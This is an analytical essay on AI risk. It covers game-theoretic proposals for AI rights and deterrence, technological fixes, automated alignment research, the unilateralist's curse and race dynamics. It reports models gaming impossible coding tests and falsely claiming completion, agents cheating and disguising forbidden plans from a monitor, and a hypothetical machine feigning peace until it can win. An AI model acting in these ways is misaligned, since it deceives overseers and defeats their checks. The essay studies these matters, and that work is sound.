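A machine that can choose when to attack may do best by waiting. If it has an even chance of winning today and expects a 95% chance in five years, it should keep the peace for now and attack later. During those five years it would behave like a machine that meant to keep the peace for good. People can work this out, which gives them a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of the growing power of Athens. The side that is stronger now has an incentive to crush the side that will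 be stronger later. A fight could therefore begin even though both sides would have preferred a lasting peace, because neither could count on the other to keep it.

### Paying a machine to keep the peace

People could try to make peace worth more to the machine. Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or their property. Corporations already have these rights, and the proposal doesn't require AI systems to be conscious. It is meant for future systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can anticipate what people will do, and are moderately powerful. By "moderately powerful", Salib and Goldstein mean very roughly human-level, so that a fight with humanity would be a real gamble.

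Under present law an AI system is property. Its owner may switch it off or retrain it for having the wrong goals, and the courts and police would side with the owner if the system resisted. Salib and Goldstein represent the result as a game in which people and AI each either attack the other or leave it alone. Switching the system off or retraining it counts as a human attack. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does: it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. So both attack, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

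Threatening to punish the AI for attacking wouldn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. Giving it only a right not to be deleted might help, but the benefit is fragile. In one version of the game, people exploit the AI and get 3,500, while the AI obeys and gets 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. But if a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is no longer enough for both sides, because the AI still needs more than 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. The AI might also doubt that people would keep respecting a right that cost them money.

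Trade can leave both sides better off. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. A court can enforce that contract, whereas a promise not to destroy each other would be worthless because whoever broke it would leave no court to enforce it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. In terms of the simpler model, *c* is now larger than *g*, so even a machine that is certain to win is better off keeping the peace. Hobbes could not offer a man with irresistible power this reason for restraint.

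Trade also avoids some of the difficulty with Shylock's appeal, because a buyer and a seller don't need to know what it is like to be each other. The AI only has to say how much computing time it wants in exchange for the vaccine.

The figure of 1,667 exchanges assumes that the machine values a gain in the distant future as much as one today. If each exchange is instead worth 0.1% less to it than the one before, even an endless series of exchanges adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but with a steady discount this is true only if the rate is below 0.06% per exchange. The rate could well be that low if an exchange takes a second. If it takes a month, the machine would have to be very patient, and confident that people wouldn't cancel its rights or replace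 it in the meantime.

Even if trade is more beneficial in the long run, both sides have to expect it to last. Salib and Goldstein point out that their game with contracts still has two stable outcomes, because each side does best to trade if the other trades and to attack if the other is about to attack. They hope that granting the rights would show the AI that people intend to trade. Both the AI and people would have to be convinced that the other side intends to trade.

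People also need something to sell. They might have it even if machines became better than people at every kind of work, because a machine that uses scarce resources for one job can't use them for another. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work. In the same way, a machine whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, so that it could use its chips entirely for the search.

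Self-interest protects people only if the machine is short of something they don't need, such as advanced chips. People need energy to live, so a machine short of energy would do better to maintain the servers itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Even where trade continues, the machine might pay too little for people to live on. The accountant can live on her $300 only while she can afford food, and a machine that wants farmland for solar panels could raise the price of food.

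Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they concern groups of people who could hurt each other and needed the same things to live, so we can't learn much from them about a trading partner that could easily win a war.

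Rights could even make a war worse by letting the AI get rich first. It could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence, which would improve its chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. For example, the law might forbid an AI to improve its own abilities without human oversight and require it to report how it uses its computing power. Penalties would have some effect because the AI would have property to lose. They also argue that in the worst case rights only delay a conflict that would otherwise have happened immediately.

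That last argument depends on Salib and Goldstein's premise that conflict is practically certain without rights. If people could have kept a particular system under control, making it rich added a danger. Salib and Goldstein reply that a system people can control wouldn't become a threat just by getting some money. This may be true, but someone has to identify those systems, and they admit it will probably be hard to know when moderately powerful systems are about to arrive. They still think it is better to grant the rights too early than too late.

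On their account, people couldn't restrain a machine by granting it rights if it had nothing to lose by fighting and nothing to gain by trading.

### Threatening a machine

People could instead try to deter an attack by making its consequences worse for the machine. Nuclear-armed states have relied on deterrence for decades, and each has a fair idea of what the others fear losing. With a machine, the difficulty that Lawrence and colleagues describe becomes a military problem, because people have to threaten something the machine would mind losing. Threatening to delete one copy wouldn't deter a machine that has a thousand others and doesn't care which of them survives.

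The threat of punishment for a failed attack also deters a machine less as failure becomes less likely. In the small model, a machine with a 95% chance of winning would keep the peace only if its loss from failure exceeded 1,700, seventeen times the original figure. With a 99% chance, the loss would have to exceed 8,900. If the machine is certain to win, no punishment for losing can deter it.

A more promising threat is one that would hurt the machine even if it won. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" system that would cripple production of the most advanced chips in an emergency. People could get by with older chips much more easily than the machine could, so carrying out the threat would hurt them less. In the model, this shrinks the prize for winning. If the machine has a 95% chance of winning and would still lose 100 in a failed attack, people would need to be able to destroy about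 84% of the prize to make peace the better choice. They would also have to keep the machine from disabling the system or stockpiling chips beforehand. And they would have to convince it that they would not trigger the system as long as it behaved, because the threat would not deter a machine that expected to lose the chips anyway.

An imperfect threat can still help deter an attack. Salib and Goldstein note that an off switch that worked only some of the time would reduce what a machine could expect to gain by attacking. They also describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and give each side an even chance of taking the rest. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so both could do better by dividing everything peacefully.

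The same arithmetic is less comforting when the sides are unequal. If the machine has a 95% chance of winning, it can expect 76% from a war, and people can expect 4%. Peace is still better for both, because they can share the 20% that war would destroy. But people might have to accept a peace that left them with 5% of everything, and most of them might then be destitute even though self-interest had prevented the war.

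*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sorts the ways humanity could survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI. In a reply to critics, they doubt that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. Goldstein's proposal with Salib for AI rights is consistent with this doubt, because they designed the rights for moderately powerful systems.

Another part of the reply is that the question concerns people's safety over thousands of years, a period in which even nation-states might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Nuclear deterrence has lasted for less than a century. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years.

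Trade and deterrence can each make up for some weaknesses of the other. A machine that people can't hurt may still avoid harming them because it profits from their work, and a machine that has no use for their work may avoid harming them because they could wreck something it needs. Neither trade nor deterrence would restrain a machine that people could neither help nor hurt.

### What moral motives could add

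Hume thought the weak creatures he imagined would still have a claim to gentle treatment. Since they could offer no threat, they would have to rely on other people's humanity. A machine with moral motives might spare people for the same reason.

In the model, a machine with a moral motive counts harm to people as its own loss. If its chance of winning is 95%, it keeps the peace as long as the harm from a successful attack takes away more than about 84 of the 100 it would gain. A dead hand would have to do just as much damage, but a moral motive doesn't depend on blowing up chip factories, and it doesn't weaken as the machine gets stronger. A large enough gain could still outweigh it. A value-rational machine would be safer in this respect if it valued the right things, because it wouldn't calculate what an attack was worth.

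The orthogonality thesis implies that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee either kind of motive. Good motives also wouldn't be enough by themselves, because the machine that cut off a town's electricity for a month might have cared about the town.

Human motives matter as well. Salib and Goldstein, citing factory farming, doubt that people would give AI systems rights out of kindness if doing so required a sacrifice. If people kept their agreements even when it was to their disadvantage, an AI would have less reason to fear that they would cancel its rights as soon as it stopped being useful. But each side would have to be able to tell that the other would keep its agreements in this way. Gauthier's bargainers can often tell who will keep a promise because they have known people all their lives. People would find it much harder to tell a machine that cared about them from one that was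 waiting until it was more likely to win a conflict, since both would behave peacefully in the meantime.

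## Can technology be counted on to solve the problems it creates?

Engineers can try to protect people without relying on a machine's conscience or self-interest. They can train it not to behave badly, fit an off switch, or use a second machine to monitor the first. Engineers have fixed many of their own mistakes before, and this approach seems to depend much less on human nature than persuading everyone to be careful does.

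### Weinberg's case for the fix

The physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, when he was director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory (Johnston, 2018, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg began from a low opinion of human reason. He argued that social problems exist because many people behave badly, and that the traditional remedy is to persuade or force them to behave more rationally, but they don't. A technical problem, he argued, requires far fewer people to make up their minds. For example, once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, organising the work was simple by comparison.

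Weinberg looked for inventions that work with people as they are. A woman on the contraceptive pill has to stay motivated every day, but one who accepts an intrauterine device has to decide only once. A safer car protects a drunk driver even when campaigns have failed to persuade him to stay sober. Weinberg even counted the hydrogen bomb as a partial fix for war, because it gives leaders a selfish reason to avoid a large one. In an earlier lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he estimated that a leader who ordered an attack would have perhaps a 50% chance of causing his own death.

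Johnston found a less appealing example in Weinberg's letters. In August 1965, harsh police treatment of a Black motorist led to a week of riots in Watts, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles. Two days after they ended, Weinberg wrote to one of President Johnson's advisers, suggesting that the government air-condition slum housing because riots seemed to happen in hot weather. He later estimated that this would cost $40 million for about 150,000 homes. He admitted that the idea was superficial and possibly heartless, but thought it might work. Residents would probably have welcomed the air conditioning, but it would not have changed how the police treated them.

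Weinberg agreed with his critics that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and that technology will never replace laws, education and persuasion. But he thought it could make hard problems easier and give people more time to solve them. This is a much more modest claim than that technology can be counted on to solve the problems it creates.

### Getting what one asked for

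In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*. He warned that people who start a machine they can't easily interrupt should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He also thought that people could react too slowly for their control to be of any use, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver can see the danger and respond.

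Suppose the electricity company's complaints system handles 1,000 calls an hour, and the manager reads the figures every Monday. If, just after she reads them, the system starts telling customers that they seem confused, it can do so on 168,000 calls before she looks again, however rational she is.

Arthur Samuel replied to Wiener in the same journal that year. He had written a program that learned to play draughts, and Wiener had used game-playing programs as evidence that machines can outdo their designers. Samuel answered that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied.

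Samuel may well have been right that machines have no will, but Wiener's warning doesn't depend on their having one. A complaints system that hides the form is doing what somebody told it to do. Samuel's reassurance also assumes that a programmer supplied the rules, and nobody supplies a language model's rules in that sense. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites developers' own figures on behaviour they presumably didn't want. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 coding tasks that were impossible to complete, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples.

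A technical fix can go wrong in the same way as the system it is meant to repair. The electricity company could install a second system to flag abusive calls, but somebody would have to tell it what to look for. If it were told to flag threats, it would miss every call that used the kindly voice.

### Calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had been disturbed to see people confide in his simple conversation program ELIZA. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement formed by living a human life. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had asked what judges know that we can't tell a computer, and thought the answer was nothing. Weizenbaum found the question obscene. He held that computers should not replace judges or psychiatrists even if they could do the work.

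Weizenbaum's doubts about what computers could understand look weaker now that language models can discuss a defendant's circumstances at length, though a plausible discussion doesn't prove understanding. His moral claim doesn't depend on how well the models perform. A defendant might reasonably want a judge who could imagine being on trial and who has to answer for the sentence. She might also prefer a machine to a judge known for his prejudices. I don't think Weizenbaum's argument settles that choice, but it explains why a higher accuracy score wouldn't be enough to decide it.

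A fix often replaces a judgement with something easier to record. The company could keep a register of customers who use ventilators and block any attempt to disconnect those customers. It should do this, because it would probably save lives. But a customer whose mother arrived last week with a ventilator may not be on the register. A clerk who heard the ventilator in the background could make an exception, but only if the company still employed clerks and allowed them to make exceptions.

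The German philosophers Max Horkheimer and Herbert Marcuse saw this as part of a longer history. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Horkheimer complained that modern people had come to treat instrumental rationality as the whole of reason. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Marcuse added that such reasoning isn't neutral, because people use it to make the existing order run more smoothly. Weinberg's plan for Watts fits both complaints, because anyone calculating the price of cooling a flat can easily avoid asking about the police. Neither complaint helps much in deciding which techniques to use, though, since the ventilator register is also a technique.

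### The robot babysitter

A cleverer machine might make better judgements than the clerk. In *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman test this hope by imagining a robot that looks after two busy parents' children. One child asks for a bowl of ice cream. The robot is meant to be "friendly" as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined it, which roughly means that it does what people ask and doesn't cause or tolerate involuntary pain, death, bodily change or interference with what is theirs.

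Ice cream seems to be allowed, but the robot has information about fat and sugar, and about children's need for some fat. The child may have eaten his dinner, or he may be very sad. If he starts eating without permission, the robot has to decide whether to stop him and how much force to use. Then he wants to climb a tree, which is probably good for him, but he might break his arm.

More computing power could help the robot estimate a child's chance of breaking an arm, but it couldn't determine how much risk of injury is worth accepting for the child to grow up brave, because people disagree about that and no measurement would end the disagreement. Keiper and Schulman conclude that to guarantee ethical behaviour in robots, people would first have to agree on the best ethical system, which they haven't done in more than two thousand years of trying.

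Keiper and Schulman's argument is strong against the claim that robots can be guaranteed to behave well, but much weaker against the hope that a robot could behave about as well as a decent babysitter. Parents leave their children with teenagers who haven't solved ethics, and a sensible robot could ring the parents to ask what to do.

In *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility*, the essay that Keiper and Schulman were answering, Rubin (2011) doubts that this is good enough. A machine that learns morality from its programmers will inherit their confusions and disagreements. It might be no worse than an average person, but people plan to give such machines far more power than an average person has. A thousand copies of one robot may also all settle the ice cream question the same way, even for families who would have objected, whereas a thousand babysitters will settle it in many different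 ways.

The designers could aim for a machine that is morally better than people. Rubin replies that people would then be like children in relation to an adult. If the machine did something that looked wrong, they couldn't tell whether it had made a mistake or had seen something they had missed. They would also have a strong incentive to defer to it, because they had built it for its better judgement.

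Rubin reports that Yudkowsky relied on one point of agreement, that everyone wants to avoid an apocalypse. Engineers who are only trying to prevent the worst outcomes don't have to settle the ice cream question first. They still have to get a machine to avoid those outcomes, and that part of the problem may be more technical.

### Who benefits from a fix

A technological fix can work as intended and still leave its users as powerless as before. Johnston suggests that Weinberg's preferred fixes might work best by moving power towards technical experts. For example, a woman can stop taking a contraceptive pill by herself, but an intrauterine device always involves a medical authority. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) describes a related objection from the philosopher Arne Naess, who thought that enthusiasm for technical solutions tends to favour present ways of life and the interests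 that benefit from them. Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007), in *Science policies for reducing societal inequities*, find it plausible that new technology in an unequal society tends to benefit mainly the rich and powerful, though they also look for kinds of research that reduce unjust inequality.

If the electricity company repaired its complaints system completely, it would answer every call honestly and correct every wrong bill. A customer who couldn't afford a correct bill would get an accurate explanation, but she would still lose her supply.

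Montemayor, whose book on humanitarian AI treats human needs as a source of vulnerability, argues that developers should base AI on international human rights agreements, and that the best way to align machines with people is through forms of attention that serve similar needs. The company would then have to ask whether the customer can live decently without power before asking how to handle her call. Starting from rights also avoids some of Keiper and Schulman's difficulty, since governments have already signed the agreements and nobody has to settle the questions of moral philosophy first. But governments often break these agreements, and a right to an adequate standard of living doesn't determine who should pay for the electricity.

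### Fixes that worked

Despite the objections so far, some technological fixes, such as spectacles, do work. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, gives spectacles as an uncontroversial example and contrasts them with nuclear power. Vaccines are a more impressive example, because they prevent disease even where people distrust each other and hospitals are badly run.

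In 2008, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson published three rules in *Nature* for telling when a technological fix is likely to work. They compared vaccination with teaching children to read, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*.

1. The technology should contain most of the causal link between problem and solution. A vaccine deals with nearly everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works despite what Sarewitz and Nelson consider a dysfunctional American health system. A reading method depends on the teacher, the school and the home.
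2. People should be able to judge the effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines have always had opponents, but their effectiveness is hard to argue against. No reading method has won lasting, widespread acceptance.
3. Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists. Doctors have been improving vaccines for more than two centuries, starting from folk wisdom. Researchers on reading are still working out how children learn.

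Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz propose using the rules to screen technologies as part of a wider process of choosing them. This seems right, because the rules predict whether a fix will work, not whether it is desirable, and a system that discourages complaints with perfect reliability might pass all three.

Some work on AI safety does fairly well by these rules. One example is training models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. This training changes the model itself, so the protection goes wherever the model goes. Researchers can count how often the model still gives harmful help, and they have standard training methods to improve on. The comparison with vaccines isn't perfect, because anyone with a copy of the weights may be able to train the protection out again. Clever people also attack the protection on purpose, whereas hardly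 anyone tries to help measles spread.

Making sure that a superintelligent machine never turns against people does much worse. Nobody has such a machine, so researchers have no core technique that they know works on one. The criteria are unclear too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't safely test for the result they care about, which is whether the system does harm once people deploy it. Getting companies to use a safety technique when it costs them money looks more like teaching children to read, since it depends on incentives and organisations.

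### Does safety help AI climb higher?

Even a fix that works may be dangerous if people respond to it by taking larger risks. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. She is four feet up and asks for chalk. The chalk would improve her grip and let her climb higher before she fell, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now than to let her break her neck later. They argue that AI safety measures may similarly delay a failure and make it worse.

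1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

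It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a failure this year would do 1 unit of damage, and the damage doubles every year the system runs. If the chance of failure is 90% each year, the expected damage from the first failure is about 1.1 units. Now suppose a safety measure reduces the yearly chance to 60%. The system will still fail eventually, but on average it will fail later, so the expected damage rises to 3 units.

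Optimists argue that safety might improve until failure is no longer certain. Cappelen and colleagues reply that it would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt that it can, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety takes precision that destruction doesn't require. Developers could also use powerful AI to improve safety, but even if safety kept pace with the danger on average, a brief lapse could be catastrophic.

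Others hope to limit the damage from a fall, for example by fixing handles to the rock that the climber can grab on the way down. Cappelen and colleagues grant that such measures can be a good idea, because they may reduce the harm even when she falls from higher up. In general, though, they expect attempts to limit the damage to meet the same obstacles, and some damage, such as deaths, can't be undone.

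A third group considers what happens after the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. We should obviously save it, even though the first attack to succeed will then be fifteen times as deadly. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI may be different, because an early disaster might make a later one less likely.

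I think this reply reveals the argument's main weakness. A climber who falls is back on the ground, but after an AI disaster, developers would still have their chips, their code and most of what they had learned, so they could start the next system close to where the last one failed. Leaving out the safety measures would then add a small disaster without preventing the large one, unless people responded to the small one by stopping or changing course. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people and institutions can apply the lessons of failures fast enough. If they are right, there is much less reason to favour an early failure.

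Some safety work does pose the danger they describe. A measure that makes a system pleasant enough to sell but not safe enough to trust may attract money and speed up the next system, especially if developers are competing. This is a reason to ask what each measure will encourage people to do, but not to reject all safety work, since some of it can succeed.

### Machines that repair machines

Optimists need safety to improve quickly, and machines might speed it up. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study involving Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They chose ten familiar failures, including deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy).

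For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and posted it for the other agents to learn from.

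The score measured how much training had closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. A model that went from 60% to 80% on a test had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of the three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring a test it found difficult. Methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions didn't count.

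For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the longer simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a company could afford far more attempts by agents.

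In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on simulated conversations covering the ten failures. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

These results count against the view that safety research must always be slow, but they are far from near-perfect safety. In side experiments on sycophancy, two runs with the complete set-up closed only about 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they note that the methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure.

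A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in others it imitated the tests in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a detected cheat. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases, and the model that confirmed the suspected ones was the same one that powered the agents.

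Bowkis and colleagues argued in May that the hardest parts of alignment research are the ones without clear tests. Before deploying a new system, somebody has to judge how likely it is to be pursuing a hidden goal. No safe test can settle this, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. If they train AI agents to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. Such mistakes could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent was pursuing a harmful goal.

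A lot of evidence can also be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a dangerous system has a 10% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is one in ten billion. If they all share the same blind spot, it is still 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' work to share more blind spots than human work does, because the agents have the same weights and training.

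The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument, and say they chose failures with existing tests partly because these are safer to automate. They also warn that some failures have no tests because they seemed too minor to measure in weaker models, and that these could become dangerous in stronger ones. Cappelen and colleagues have a similar worry. A company could train away every failure it knows how to measure, take that success as a reason to build a more powerful system, and then encounter a failure that nobody had thought to test for.

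Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict such failures before they appear, which would be another technological fix. If it worked, it would give people the kind of extra time Weinberg hoped for. The company's managers would still have to decide whether to use that time to look for the predicted failure or release the new system before the end of the quarter.

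## Why do sensible people make dangerous decisions about AI?

Managers who release a system before the end of the quarter may be careful people, but Bostrom's best-known image of the danger makes them sound reckless. He imagines an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly make themselves more intelligent, and writes that, faced with it, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes the passage, in which the children don't know when the bomb will go off but can hear a faint ticking if they hold it to an ear. Chace's *Book review superintelligence* quotes the next part, where Bostrom says the sensible thing would be to put the bomb down gently, leave the room and fetch an adult. Bostrom doesn't expect every child to be sensible, and Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* includes his prediction that "some little idiot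 is bound to press the ignite button".

Sensible people could still cause an AI disaster. If enough people are in a position to cause one, one of them will probably misjudge the risk, even if each is careful. Two developers who each fear that the other will get a powerful AI first may both rush to build it. Or someone may take a dangerous step because an AI that is usually right has told them it is safe. Teaching people to be more rational would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

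### Ten careful developers

Suppose ten developers could each carry out a project that is too dangerous. All of them want what is best for everyone, they study the evidence separately, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the project is safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. With twenty developers, that chance rises to about 64%.

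Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each agent's estimate of a project's value is the true value *V* plus an independent random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is at most *x*, an agent mistakes a harmful project for a good one with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and at least one of *N* agents does so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For example, if the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the project's true value is −1, each agent has about a 16% chance of thinking the project worthwhile. With four agents, the chance that at least one thinks so is about a half.

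In this model, the project goes ahead too often because the most hopeful estimate decides, even though nobody is selfish and the errors are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. Adding people to the group tends to bring its average estimate closer to the truth while pushing its highest estimate further above it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 and reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and hadn't, but one person doing so was enough to give Australia its most hated pest.

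Requiring two of the ten developers to agree before anyone can start reduces the risk from 40% to 8.6%, because in most of the bad cases only one developer is mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a majority vote. Developers who can't talk to each other can instead set a higher standard for acting. In one version of the model, where the bell curves for projects' values and for errors both have a standard deviation of 1, two agents should each act only if the project looks at least 0.54 better than doing nothing, and four agents only if it looks at least 1 better.

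The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the unilateralist's curse depends on naive deciders, who ignore what they could learn from other people's behaviour. A developer who notices that nine others could have gone ahead and didn't has a reason to reconsider. But she may not know why they held back. They might have judged the project too dangerous, or lacked enough chips.

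People don't seem to allow often enough for the possibility that others know more than they do. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Any participant could impose a risky event on the whole group, and everyone had the same goal but different information. Participants often acted when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad outcome held them back, but usually not enough. It did reduce the tendency to act too often when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. This is mildly encouraging about the handful of companies at the front of AI development, but less so about the larger number that will be able to build the same systems a few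 years later.

Another objection, made in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that people who acted without permission have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have left earlier societies with too little independent action. Ellsberg's case matters for AI because an employee who warns the public about a dangerous project is also acting alone, so a norm broad enough to stop the most optimistic developer could also stop her from speaking out.

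### When everyone makes the same mistake

The figures of 40% and 8.6% depend on the developers' mistakes being independent. If the same things mislead all ten developers, so that either all of them misjudge the project or none does, the chance that somebody goes ahead drops from 40% to 5%. But requiring two developers to agree no longer helps, because the second makes the same mistake as the first, just as a second safety test adds nothing if it has the same blind spot.

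Real developers are somewhere in between. They read much of the same research and hire from each other, and if they ask AI systems for advice, their errors may become more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors moved together perfectly. Some answers may have leaked into the training data, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the models' errors were clearly not independent.

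Copies of one model can be even less useful as a group. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. By the usual formula, *N* opinions with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so ten agents are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. When ten honest agents traded in a simulated prediction market, the market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

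### A race between reasonable firms

Now suppose the developers judge the danger correctly and are competing for customers. Two firms have each built a powerful system, and each can either test it for six months or release it now. The market is worth 100, and they split it equally if they make the same choice. If only one releases now, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each untested release risks an accident that would hurt the whole industry, and this risk costs each firm 15 on average. These numbers are invented.

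| | Firm B tests | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −5, B gets 75 |
| **Firm A releases now** | A gets 75, B gets −5 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Salib and Goldstein's game between people and AI. Each firm gains 25 by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and get 20 each, though they would get 50 each if neither released. The table doesn't count the harm the accident would do to people who own no share in either firm.

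More rationality wouldn't help, because both firms have already worked out their best move. A fine of 40 for untested releases would help, because each firm would then do better by testing, whatever the other did. Both firms might even lobby for the fine. The race would also end if the expected cost of accidents to each firm from an untested release were more than 40 instead of 15. So competition is most dangerous when firms don't pay for most of the damage they risk, or don't believe the risk is real.

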